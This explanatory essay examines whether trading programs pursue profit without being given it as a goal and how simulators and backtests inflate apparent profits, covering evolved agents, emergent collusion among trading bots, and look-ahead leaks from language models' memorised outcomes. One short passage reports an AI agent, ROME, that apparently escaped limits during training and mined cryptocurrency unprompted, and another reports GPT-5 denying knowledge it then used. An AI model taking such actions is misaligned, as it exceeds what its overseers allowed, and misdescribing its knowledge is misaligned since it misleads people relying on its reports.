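Active inference has no separate reward signal. The agent starts with a probability distribution over what it expects to observe, called its prior preferences, and acts so that its observations fit them. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, acknowledge that one can treat the logarithm of such a preference as a reward function, or the reverse. For example, if a designer makes a closing balance of $1,010 about 2.7 times as probable as one of $1,000 in the agent's prior preferences, the higher balance is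 worth one extra point of reward. The two methods can still lead to different behaviour. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent divides its time among states in proportion to their prior probability.

The same paper includes agents with no built-in preference for reward. Sajid and colleagues removed the reward signal from a small game called FrozenLake. Their active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model of the game, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent did not. They also let agents learn preferences from their experience and found that such an agent can settle into behaviour that minimises reward as ordinarily defined, so a trading agent of this type might learn to prefer losing money.

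Evolution can produce profitable behavior without giving any individual agent an objective. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of populations of more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to about a million squares. A small neural network controls each agent, which receives no reward and doesn't learn during its life. An agent that has collected enough resources can produce a child, which gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. An agent that runs short of water or energy loses health and eventually dies.

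Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips between the water and the food on dry land, more reliably in large worlds than in small ones. Agents that could see their surroundings became better at foraging and attacking. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that "there's no learning signal, so the only way an agent changes is through mutation". He also said that agents that gather resources well reproduce more, so their traits spread. The researchers wrote the rules that make resources necessary for survival and reproduction, and those rules take the place of a reward.

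In a market version of this experiment, cash would replace food and bankrupt agents would die. If two strategies started with equal populations and one grew 2% faster per generation, it would be about a thousand times as large as the other after 350 generations. The population would end up consisting almost entirely of agents that made a profit, because the simulation would have removed the others, even though no agent had an instruction to make one.

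Designers can also combine profit with a reward that the agent generates internally. Suri, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *TradeR*, trained an agent on minute-by-minute prices of 35 American stocks and added a reward term they call intrinsic motivation. The term depends on how erratically prices and volumes have been moving, and is meant to steer the agent away from surprising situations. Without it, the agent learned slowly and failed to find profitable strategies. The rest of the reward was the agent's account balance, so summarising the result as "intrinsic motivation taught an agent to trade" would leave out the profit objective.

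Suri and colleagues also tried two other rewards based on money, but the balance worked best. When they rewarded the gain or loss at each step, the rewards were too noisy for the agent to learn much. When they rewarded the total profit since the start, the agent often made an early gain and then stopped trading. All three rewards were meant to encourage making money, yet they produced noticeably different traders, so "it was told to make a profit" is a rather loose description.

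An agent driven only by curiosity would be a better test of trading without a profit motive. In a range of simulated environments, the agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) received no reward except the error in their own predictions, which pushed them towards whatever they could not yet predict. In a stock market, such an agent would probably keep returning to the most erratic stock, whether or not trading it made money, so consistent profits would need explaining.

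A language model can learn to pursue profit from its training text, even though its basic training objective is only to predict the next word. That text includes a great deal of writing by and about investors, nearly all of whom want their accounts to grow. Someone who asks a model to "look after this portfolio" implies a profit goal without stating one. The text also includes the slogan "buy low, sell high", so a model that follows this advice hasn't discovered it independently.

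A researcher can also introduce a profit objective after the program has finished running. If ten independent strategies with no merit each run for a year, the chance that at least one shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.3 or better is about 64%. Publishing only that run selects for profit much as evolution does, and so does adjusting the horizon or the market until the program makes money. In both cases the researcher is pursuing profit, but the code would not show it.

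### Unprogrammed strategies

A program can surprise its designers with a strategy while pursuing exactly the objective they gave it. Wissner-Gross told io9 that in an early version of the balancing experiment, Entropica controlled an agent on a pogo stick and found that pushing up and down repeatedly in a certain way could "break" the simulation. Nobody had programmed that trick, but its objective was still path entropy.

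An experiment with simulated traders clarifies the difference between a strategy and an objective. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market. In the basic version, two programs are given an asset's true value before they trade. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker, who sees only the total of all orders, sets the price. A program that orders x units earns (v − p)x, where v is the true value and p is the price. Each program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each order in each situation, and updates it after every trade. It remembers only the previous period's price and value, and it can't communicate with the other program.

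Large orders push the price towards the true value and shrink the profit on each unit, so the two programs would earn more if both held back. Suppose the true value is $12 above the usual price, each unit ordered raises the price by $1, and there are no random orders. If the programs compete, each orders 4 units. The price rises by $8, which leaves $4 of profit per unit and $16 for each program. If both order only 3 units, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18. But if one orders 3, the other earns the most by ordering 4.5, which brings it $20.25 and leaves its rival with $13.50, so holding back is hard to sustain without an agreement.

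The programs in the study learned to hold back anyway, in two ways. When there was little random trading, they responded to unusual prices by trading aggressively, which cut everyone's profits and so made it costly for either program to stop holding back. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back by mistake, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If an aggressive order did badly by chance, the program lowered its estimate of what such orders would earn and stopped placing them, so it never got the results that would have corrected the estimate. Since both programs made the same mistake, both earned more than they would have under competition.

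In *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025) that the researchers knew exactly what was in the code and that nothing in it referred explicitly to collusion. This is good evidence that the programs' strategy was unprogrammed, but no evidence that their goal was, because the code rewarded each program for its trading profit in every period.

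Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, while the study's own abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". He has a point, but renaming the behavior would not change the orders, the profits, or what the experiment shows about strategies and objectives.

The same caution applies outside trading. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that an AI agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to. ROME's developers, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, were training it by reinforcement learning (*Let It Flow*, 2025), so it did have a stated objective. The mining alone isn't enough to tell whether it had also acquired a goal of making money.

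## What profit in a simulated market shows

If a stock cycles between $90 and $110, a trader who buys at the bottom and sells at the top gains 22% per cycle. Reinvesting everything for ten cycles multiplies the account by (110/90)¹⁰, or about 7.4. A 1% cost on each purchase and each sale lowers the gain to just under 20% per cycle and the ten-cycle multiple to about 6.1.

This account grows exponentially, like Entropica's, but that growth comes from reinvesting and isn't evidence of a clever trader. Someone who followed the same rule but bought 100 shares each time would make $2,000 a cycle before costs, so their account would grow linearly.

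The rule is also easy to find. If a program picks a buying price and a selling price at random from inside the band, the buying price has a one in two chance of being lower, and every such pair makes money before costs. Costs matter more in a narrow band. With the same 1% charge and a band from $99 to $101, each cycle multiplies the money by 101/99 × 0.99², or 0.9999, which is a tiny loss. Whoever sets the band and the costs therefore decides whether a profit is possible.

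### Prices that return to an average

Simulated prices usually have some randomness. A common choice is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which a price wanders but tends to return to an average:

dP = κ(m − P)dt + σdB

P is the price, m is the average, and κ (kappa) sets how strongly the price returns to the average. dt is a short time, dB is a random shock with an average of zero, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because the shocks average out, the expected change is κ(m − P)dt, which is positive below the average and negative above it. With m = $100 and κ = 0.1 a day, a stock at $92 tends to rise by about 80 cents a day at first. Anyone who knows m can tell whether the price is expected to rise or fall whenever P differs from m. *Multi-asset optimal execution and statistical arbitrage strategies under Ornstein-Uhlenbeck dynamics* (2021) shows that when trading is free, the best rule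 is to own the stock below the average and short it above. Shorting means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.

A trader who owns one share for every dollar the price is below m, and is short one for every dollar it is above, has an expected profit of κ(m − P)² a day. In the long run (m − P)² averages σ²/(2κ), so the profit averages σ²/2 whatever the value of κ, or $2 a day if σ is $2. The profit comes from the random shocks, since each one pushes the price away from an average to which it later tends to return.

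An agent that plans by running the simulator's own dynamics forward, as the 2013 trading program may have done, already has all this information. The 2021 study similarly tested its strategy on 1,500 simulated price paths with the same parameters used to compute the strategy. This is a reasonable way to check how a strategy's profits vary, but it can't show that any real price returns to an average. *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (2025) studies a harder problem, in which the trader must estimate the average from past prices.

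A program can also learn the rule without being given the equation. In *Machine Learning for Trading*, Ritter used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. His program learned to trade a simulated price of this type profitably, even after costs. IBTimes UK reported that he built an artificial market he knew allowed a profitable strategy, to see whether a machine would find it. This is a fair test of a learning method. In *Reinforcement Learning With Continuous States*, Ritter and Tran are careful to say that reinforcement learning can discover such opportunities "when they exist".

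### A market with no predictable moves

The opposite case is a null market, a price series built so that no strategy can have a positive expected profit. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) states the condition that the next return has an expected value of zero, given everything known beforehand. An agent that holds x shares when the price changes by ΔP makes a profit of xΔP on that step. It has to choose x before the price moves, using only the past, so its expected profit is x times zero. This is true of every step and every way of choosing x, so the expected total over a fixed period is also zero, and trading costs make it negative.

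The argument holds only if the size of positions and the length of the period are limited. A gambler who bets $1 on a fair coin, doubles the bet after each loss and stops at the first win seems certain to gain $1. With a limit of ten bets, the gambler wins $1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses $1,023 in the other, so the average gain is zero. A short demonstration of this strategy would nearly always show a profit.

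A trading strategy with zero expected profit can still end some runs far ahead. Suppose a stock rises or falls by 10% at each step with equal probability, and an account is always fully invested in it. After 100 steps, the account's expected balance equals its starting balance, but a typical run, with 50 rises and 50 falls, loses about 40%. About one run in 35 has at least 60 rises and ends with at least 4.5 times its initial money. A video of such a run would look much like a program growing its account exponentially.

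Real stock prices resemble the null market more than the range-traded one. Lussange, Lazarevich and colleagues (2019), in *Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, summarise evidence that the correlation between a stock's earlier and later returns is basically zero, except over very short intervals such as half an hour. A strategy could still work if prices depend on the past in more complicated ways, or on information other than past prices. But real stocks have no pattern as obvious as that of the range-traded stock, whose price always falls after reaching $110.

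### Profit without a goal or intelligence

Some simulated markets reward almost any behaviour. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Each buyer had a private value for the goods and each seller had a cost, and no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. With this restriction alone, the traders together made close to 100% of the largest total gain they could have made. This percentage is called the market's allocative efficiency.

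This result concerns the whole market rather than any one trader's profit. If a buyer values an item at $10 and it costs the seller $6, a trade at $7 gives the buyer $3 and the seller $1, while a trade at $9 gives the buyer $1 and the seller $3. The total gain is $4 either way. Because losing trades are banned, no program can lose money, however bad its bids are.

Even the result for the whole market has limits. Hanifan and Cartlidge note in *Fools Rush In* that later work found it holds only when supply and demand are roughly symmetric. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the result but finds that it depends crucially on an unnoticed assumption about the market's rules. Sunder (2022) writes in *Importance of Being Intelligent* that traders' intelligence affects some market outcomes but has little effect on others.

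Traders with a profit goal and far more intelligence can do worse than random traders. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which one language model controlled all 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with instructions to maximise profit. Average efficiency in a round ranged from 36% to 91%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest figures, because its traders kept improving their offers by one cent and many rounds ended before they had traded. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini had the highest. The rules differed from Gode and Sunder's, so these figures don't show that random traders would beat language models in the same market.

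In *Methods Matter* (2020), Cliff and Rollins compared the individual profits of six trading programs in pairs. Each trader receives a limit price, as if from a client, and its profit is the difference between that limit and the price at which it trades. Three of the programs, AA, GDX and ZIP, use methods from AI, and a fourth is Gode and Sunder's random trader. The fifth, Shaver, simply improves on the best current price by one cent. The even simpler Giveaway always offers to trade at its limit, which seems to guarantee a profit of zero.

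Giveaway makes money because an order that meets an earlier offer trades at the earlier offer's price. If Giveaway has a limit of $120 and bids $120 while a seller is asking $100, it pays $100 and makes $20. The exchange's rules produce the profit, and Giveaway needs no information about the market.

Cliff and Rollins tested each pair in markets of 20 buyers and 20 sellers, running 1,000 sessions for each of 19 splits between the two programs. They repeated this in two simulators, with steady and moving price levels, for a total of 1,140,000 sessions. In the most realistic setting, Giveaway, which has no intelligence, beat two of the three AI programs. It made a higher average profit than GDX in 13,538 of 19,000 sessions and very narrowly beat ZIP, with a higher profit in 9,835 sessions, or 52%. It lost to AA and to Shaver.

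The choice of simulator mattered as much as the choice of program. With a moving price level, GDX beat ZIP in 12,986 sessions when the simulator paused the market while each program computed, but in only 5,007 when the programs ran in parallel and slow ones could miss a trade. Running the programs in parallel reversed the results of seven of the 15 pairings. Hanifan and Cartlidge modelled computing time differently and found that Shaver beat AA, although AA had won that pairing in all four of Cliff and Rollins's settings.

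None of this profit comes from predicting prices. Giveaway depends on a client's limit price, which someone investing their own savings in a stock does not have. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) is closer to ordinary speculation, since it replays recorded prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%, a random trader lost 0.13%, and an agent running the small language model GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.77%. The test is weak evidence for the rule because it covered only four episodes, and one of them supplied $64 of the rule's $67 profit.

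### Strategies evolved in artificial markets

Dewhurst, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving ab initio trading strategies in heterogeneous environments*, tested whether strategies that succeed in simulated markets also succeed on real prices. They used small neural networks that evolved entirely in artificial markets. Each market also contained several other kinds of trader, including some who followed recent price moves and some who bet against them. After each generation, the researchers drew a group of 17 networks, ranked them by profit and chose one at random to survive. The top network had a one in two chance of being chosen, the second a one in four chance, and so on. Randomly altered copies of the survivor replaced the other 16.

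Selection therefore gave the networks a profit objective from outside. They lost money at first but soon became the most successful traders, and their wealth levelled off after about 40 generations. The experiment covered 240,000 simulated markets.

For the test on real prices, Dewhurst and colleagues took the best network from the tenth generation of each of their 100 runs. They let these networks trade on the euro-dollar and pound-dollar exchange rates from 2010 to 2015, kept the five that made the most money, and tested those five on rates from 2016 to mid-2019. The five made an average profit of about 27 cents per roughly 16-day episode, clearly above zero. This was a proper test on held-out data, and the networks' internal settings never changed in response to real prices.

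It is much less clear that evolution in the simulator was responsible. The evolved networks as a group did little better than random ones, with an estimated probability of only 76% that their average profit was higher. Unlike the rest, the five had been selected on six years of real prices. A useful control would have been to pick the best five of 100 random networks on the 2010–15 data in the same way and test them on the later years. The study tested 20 random networks but did not select among them, so its results can't separate the effect of evolution from that of selection.

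The test also left out trading costs. Dewhurst and colleagues argue that a constant cost matters less as the number of contracts grows, but this is true only of a fixed fee per order, not of a charge on every contract. An episode contains 100,000 ten-second steps, so costs could easily use up 27 cents if the networks traded often. Data on real traders' waiting orders was too expensive, so the networks received simulated figures for those as well.

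The study's appendix includes an argument that a rule for cutting losses can make a strategy with zero expected profit profitable on average. This conflicts with the null-market result. If a price moves up or down by $1 twice, holding one share gives four equally likely results: +$2, $0, $0 and −$2. The appendix's formula would replace the −$2 with −$1 and leave the other results unchanged, which raises the average to 25 cents. But a rule that sells after a $1 loss also sells when the price falls and then recovers, so the results are +$2, $0, −$1 and −$1, and the average is still zero.

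The study's biggest limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the researchers had never used the strategies to trade real money. They don't appear to have published a live test since, so the study remains a promising backtest.

### What simulators leave out

Trading costs are easy to leave out of a simulation. *TradeTrap* (2025), a test of language-model agents trading about 100 American stocks, excludes fees and slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get. *OOM-RL* (2026) warns that simulated trading encourages models to exploit the assumption that trading is free. A program that makes thousands of tiny gains may look excellent in such a simulation but lose money once fees and slippage are counted.

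Many simulators also ignore the effect of the agent's own orders on the price. In real markets, according to Lussange and colleagues, this effect grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. An account can keep growing exponentially only while it is small compared with the market. After 100 cycles without costs, $1,000 in the range-traded account would become about $519 billion, and nobody could spend that much on one stock without pushing its price far above $90.

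Replaying real prices doesn't solve this problem. *EvoMarket* (2026) points out that market records contain only the path prices took, not the path they would have taken under different conditions. *Traders in a Strange Land* (2021) notes that using a strategy does affect the market in simulators where the agents trade with one another. But the result then depends on how well the simulated traders represent real ones.

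Real traders also adapt. If many people noticed that a stock always turned at $90, some would buy at $91 to get in first, others at $92, and the band would shrink until it was no longer worth trading. *Deep Q-Learning Market Makers in a Multi-Agent Simulated Stock Market* (2021) gives an example with market makers, traders who profit by offering to both buy and sell. When two trained programs with fixed strategies competed against a third that was still learning, the two fixed programs performed very well only until around the 175th to 200th simulation.

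Finally, prices can start to behave differently. Britain kept the pound within an official band against the German mark until September 1992, when it gave up and the pound fell below the band. Anyone who had bought pounds near the bottom of the band, expecting it to hold as it always had, lost money. Smaller changes are common, and *Evolving intraday foreign exchange trading strategies utilizing multiple instruments price series* (2014) cites research finding that the profits of fixed trading rules in currency markets varied substantially over time.

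Few studies measure how much profit disappears outside the simulator. *Algorithmic Trading with Fitted Q Iteration and Heston Model* (Le, 2018) reports an average Sharpe ratio of 2.64 for 100 agents in a simulated market whose price returned to an average, and 0.785 for 450 agents trading real American stocks between 2012 and 2017. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Le trained the second set of agents on a different simulated price, with almost nothing to predict. The most common return among these agents was zero, since they had learned that trading was costly and hardly traded.

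In *Performance Analysis of a Counter-intuitive Automated Stock-Trading Agent*, Yu and Stone tested a program that sold Microsoft shares after every price rise and bought after every fall. This strategy earns a fixed sum per cycle if the price swings evenly around a level. They fitted a model of such swings to each of 12 days in December 2002, using that day's trend and average swing, and then ran the program on the actual prices in a simulator that charged no commission. The model predicted a profit every day, for a total of about $219,000. The program made money on six days and lost about $95,000 overall. A fee of 1.4 cents a share would have turned even its best day into a loss.

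The program still won a trading contest in the same simulator in March 2003. On the worst day of the final, Microsoft's price rose steadily and the program lost $71,397. It lost $126,171 over the whole final but took first place because its only remaining rival lost $174,203.

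## How backtests let in information from the future

A backtest has look-ahead if it uses information that did not exist at the time of the trade. For example, Yu and Stone's model of Microsoft's price used each day's trend and average swing, which nobody can know until the day is over. The reported return can look ordinary, so finding the leak requires checking the data, the code and, if a language model makes the decisions, what the model has memorized.

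### News from after the close

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measures how much the timing of news can matter. It introduces rta-bench-1, a backtest in which language models trade 56 large American stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang began with a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and shorts it after a miss or a cut.

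On the 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one close to the next. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when Wang made each headline available only after its minute of publication and began trades at the next opening price.

The New York market closes at 16:00, and companies often release their results shortly afterwards. A headline from 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so matching by date puts the two in the same row. The backtest buys at a price from five minutes before the news. Suppose a stock closes at $100, good news comes out at 16:05, and the stock opens at $104 the next morning and stays there. The backtest buys at $100 and records a gain of 4%, while a real trader who acts on the headline at the open pays $104 and makes nothing.

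In Wang's data, 178 headlines came out after the close. Trades on these headlines earned 103.0 basis points each on average when timed by calendar date, but lost 8.3 when timed by publication. Their gains under calendar-date timing were larger than the backtest's total profit, so the other trades must have lost money on average even with the leak.

Matching by date lets the rule see the news early and trade at an old price. Wang separated these advantages by showing language models each evening's headlines before they chose their trades, but still having them trade at the next open. Their decisions were not measurably better than those made without the early news. On stocks with evening news, their decisions earned 0.00% relative to an S&P 500 fund over the next five days when measured from the open, and 0.53% when measured from the previous close, although chance could explain even the 0.53%.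 The old price therefore seems to matter more than the early news, at least for the two models tested.

Matching headlines to returns by date lets in much more future information for some kinds of news than for others. Wang sorted headlines from all three periods into 22 groups by subject and by whether the news was good or bad. Five groups seemed to predict the next day's return when matched by date, but none did when matched by minute. For bad earnings news, matching by minute cut the apparent profit from shorting the stock from 0.79% to 0.08%. About 39% of earnings headlines came out after the close, compared with 1% of headlines about analysts' ratings, so a strategy that trades on earnings is far more exposed to this error than one that trades on ratings.

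Some headlines lack a reliable timestamp. If a headline has a date but no time, rta-bench-1 holds it back until the end of that day. At worst, this hides a real profit, which seems better than risking a false one by showing the news too early.

### Companies that went on to succeed

A backtest of 2020 that trades "today's largest companies" uses information from the future to choose its stocks, because nobody in January 2020 knew which companies those would be. Holding equal amounts of the 56 stocks in rta-bench-1 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. When the market fell in 2022, the 56 stocks lost 12.4% and SPY lost 18.6%. The advantage was missing in 2026, the only period recent enough for the list to contain little hindsight, when the stocks returned 11.4% and SPY returned 12.1%. Part of the difference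 in the earlier years may come from the equal weighting, since SPY holds more of the biggest companies.

Survivorship bias is a related problem that arises when a database leaves out companies that failed. Suppose someone puts $10 into each of ten companies. Five double, three stay where they are and two go bankrupt, so $100 becomes $130. If the database leaves out the bankrupt companies, it shows $80 becoming $130, and the gain appears to be 62.5% instead of 30%.

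Early tests of trading by language models were very exposed to both problems. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists one system that its developers tested on three stocks for three months and another tested on five stocks for six months. Many such tests used well-known stocks like Tesla and Amazon, which were famous partly because they had already risen a lot. In response, Li, Kim and colleagues built FINSABER, a backtesting framework with prices, news and company filings from 2000 to 2024. It includes stocks that have since left the market and chooses from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time.

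One study reran two published language-model strategies, FinMem and FinAgent. It tested them on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft over two decades, and Tesla was the only one where they clearly earned more per year than holding the stock. On 91 randomly chosen stocks, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent made 4.5%, while holding the same stocks made 6.7%. On stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than holding, at 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38.

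FINSABER changes the period and the stocks together, so we can't tell from these results how much of the original success came from hand-picking. Some of it had another cause, because when Li, Kim and colleagues reran FinMem with GPT-4o on the same stock, Tesla, over the original six months, it gained 5% instead of the published 62%. They don't establish why, though they note that earlier studies left out details such as trading costs.

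Wang points out that the long test also covers years described in the language models' training data. That should have helped the two strategies, so their poor results on random stocks are more convincing.

### Outcomes the model has read about

A language model learns from text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. That text includes articles about how prices moved and why. If the cutoff is in 2026 and the backtest covers 2022, the model may have learned from reports of what happened next, even if every price and headline in its prompt has the correct timestamp.

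Wang tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a February 2026 cutoff, by asking how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022 without showing it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is statistically compatible with zero. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model from Meta.

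A model may recall an outcome without using it in a forecast. Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to forecast 20-day moves from market data, once with the companies' real names and once without. The names did not improve its forecasts, even though it had information about those companies. The recall test therefore shows that a leak is possible, but it doesn't measure how much profit the leak produces.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect on profits. They ran five published trading agents, all using GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.8% and 13.4%. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, so a ratio of 2 would have fallen to about 0.8 to 1.

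Memory would produce this fall, but the fall is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. A Sharpe ratio estimated from six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so any one agent's fall from 2 to 0.8 could easily be luck. All five agents' ratios fell, but the agents used the same model and traded from the same group of stocks in the same months, so their results aren't five independent tests. The strategies might also have worked better in 2021 for reasons unrelated to memory.

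The paper's results don't fully support the claim in its introduction that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff. From July 2024 to June 2025, an agent called HedgeAgents made more than a buy-and-hold investor on each of the six assets in the study. On Nvidia, it gained 54%, compared with 28% for buy-and-hold. But the six assets, which included Tesla and Bitcoin, were also well-known winners, so this isn't good evidence of skill either.

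Li, Zeng and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an important event or replacing the prices with a random walk. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, and they conclude from this that the agents were reciting what they had memorised. That may be right, but the predictions of an agent that always answered "buy" would never change either, even if it had memorised nothing.

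Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment that created the leak on purpose. They gave two small language models extra training on financial data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by 22% and 18%. The 2022 test alone would have suggested that the training had made both models much better forecasters.

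### A statistical test for remembered outcomes

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test that doesn't need a test period after the model's training cutoff. They give a model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the stock rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers then add the probabilities the model assigned to "up" and "down". The total ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher total means the model is more confident that it remembers the day.

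On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its stock rose by as much as 318%. Llama-3.3-70B, another Meta model, assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" when given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise. If this model predicts a rise from the Kodak headline in a backtest, nobody can tell whether it inferred the rise from the news or had memorized it.

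The test looks for the difference across many companies and days. Let F be the model's forecast from a headline (−1 for bad, 0 for neutral, 1 for good), L the recall probability and Y the stock's return on the next day. The researchers fit the equation

Y = β₁F + β₂L + β₃(F × L) + error

The return associated with a one-step better forecast is then β₁ + β₃L. If the model forecasts from the headline alone, β₃ should be zero, because the model's recall of the next day should make no difference. If it also uses memorized outcomes, its forecasts will be more accurate where L is high, and β₃ will be positive.

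They applied this to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. A forecast one step better was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in L raised that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. Even without a headline, returns were about 0.26 points higher when the model answered the recall question with a confident "up" than on days when it expressed no recall.

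A positive β₃ can also result from large price moves. The model's average recall was highest in 2020, when prices moved violently, and a correct forecast goes with a larger return on a day of large moves, whether or not the model remembers that day. Gao and colleagues also report that the effect disappears for headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff. This is a weak check because L was below 0.0001 for every company and day in that year, which left almost no differences in recall for the equation to use.

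The test can indicate a leak but doesn't measure its size, so it can't correct the backtest's profit for the leak. It is still useful as a warning, and it is easy to run because it needs only the model's answers and their probabilities.

### Hidden names and declared dates

The most obvious remedy is to hide the companies' identities and the dates from the model. The blind version of rta-bench-1 renames companies S01, S02 and so on, replaces dates with day numbers, and starts every price series at 100. It also removes company names and the names of well-known people and products from the headlines.

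A model could still recognise a famous period from the pattern of its prices. In early 2020, for example, the S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and was back at a new high by August. Hiding names also changed how the models invested. In 38 of 43 pairs of runs, their portfolios moved more closely with the market when they could see the real names. The difference in profit between a named and a blind run therefore reflects both what the model remembers and how much market risk it takes.

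Two easier approaches are to tell the model to act as if it were living on the date of the trade, or to ask it which outcomes it already knows and drop those cases. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, stock prices and interest rates. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of these, mostly leaving out numbers that anyone could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27%.

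GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. When it said it did not know a fact, it still answered correctly 61% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly "guessed" $55.51. A researcher who kept only the facts that GPT-5 said it did not know would therefore still include many that it knew.

Telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date worked no better. When the date was the end of the month before each fact, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. When told that it was 31 December 2020, it again denied knowing Intel's January price and "predicted" $55.51. The instruction changed how GPT-5 described its answers, and a backtest would have counted them as remarkable forecasts.

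Models' answers can also overstate their knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but its answers still indicated that it knew facts from as late as early 2023. This complicates the statistical test above, which used the same model and treats a confident "up" or "down" as a sign of memory. Some of the confident answers for 2021 to 2023 may have been unfounded. However, the two studies tested different things, and a model could fail to recall an exact price but still recall that the stock had risen sharply.

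### Later tests and models with older text

Testing a model only on dates after its training cutoff prevents it from using remembered outcomes, if the cutoff is right. Qian and colleagues found that developers' stated cutoffs were mostly cautious, with the models' knowledge ending on or before the stated date. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer says, while Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy had faded ten quarters before its official cutoff.

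Using only data from after a model's training cutoff makes the test short. A model released six months after its cutoff has six months of clean history at release, and the next version's training data may include those months. Replays of recent events, such as *PredictionMarketBench*, run into the same problem when newer models come out. No current language model has close to the 16 years of clean history needed to test a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

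Testing a model on the live market instead of on historical data keeps out information from the future. *Time Travel is Cheating* proposes DeepFund, which tests language models this way. But researchers can't repeat a live test to see whether its result was a fluke, or run next year's model on this year's trading days under the same conditions.

Researchers have also built models from scratch using only text from before a chosen date, so the models cannot have memorized later outcomes. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, all with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models scored between 25% and 30% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, which is roughly chance, so they had hardly any measurable knowledge even of the past. Gao and colleagues mention a larger model of this kind with 4 billion parameters, but the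 Llama model they used has 70 billion.

### Replaying decisions with a random future

None of these remedies would catch a mistake in the backtest's own code. To find such mistakes, Wang saves all of a model's replies during a run and replays them on copies of the market in which all prices and headlines after a chosen cut-off day are random. Every prompt up to that day must match the original character for character. If one differs, information from after the cut-off has reached it.

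To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs. The leaks were headlines matched by calendar date, the next day's return, clock times four hours too early, and a few headlines dated three days too early. The check caught 36 of the 48 leaks. It missed the others because the agents decided only once every five trading days, while the cut-offs fell at fixed points in each period.

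Suppose an agent decides on Wednesday and its prompt wrongly includes Wednesday evening's headlines. If the cut-off is Wednesday's close, the check randomizes those headlines, the prompt changes, and the check finds the leak. A Thursday cut-off misses the leak because the headlines stay the same. A Tuesday cut-off also misses it, because the check doesn't compare Wednesday's prompt. Once Wang moved every cut-off to a decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unaltered code.

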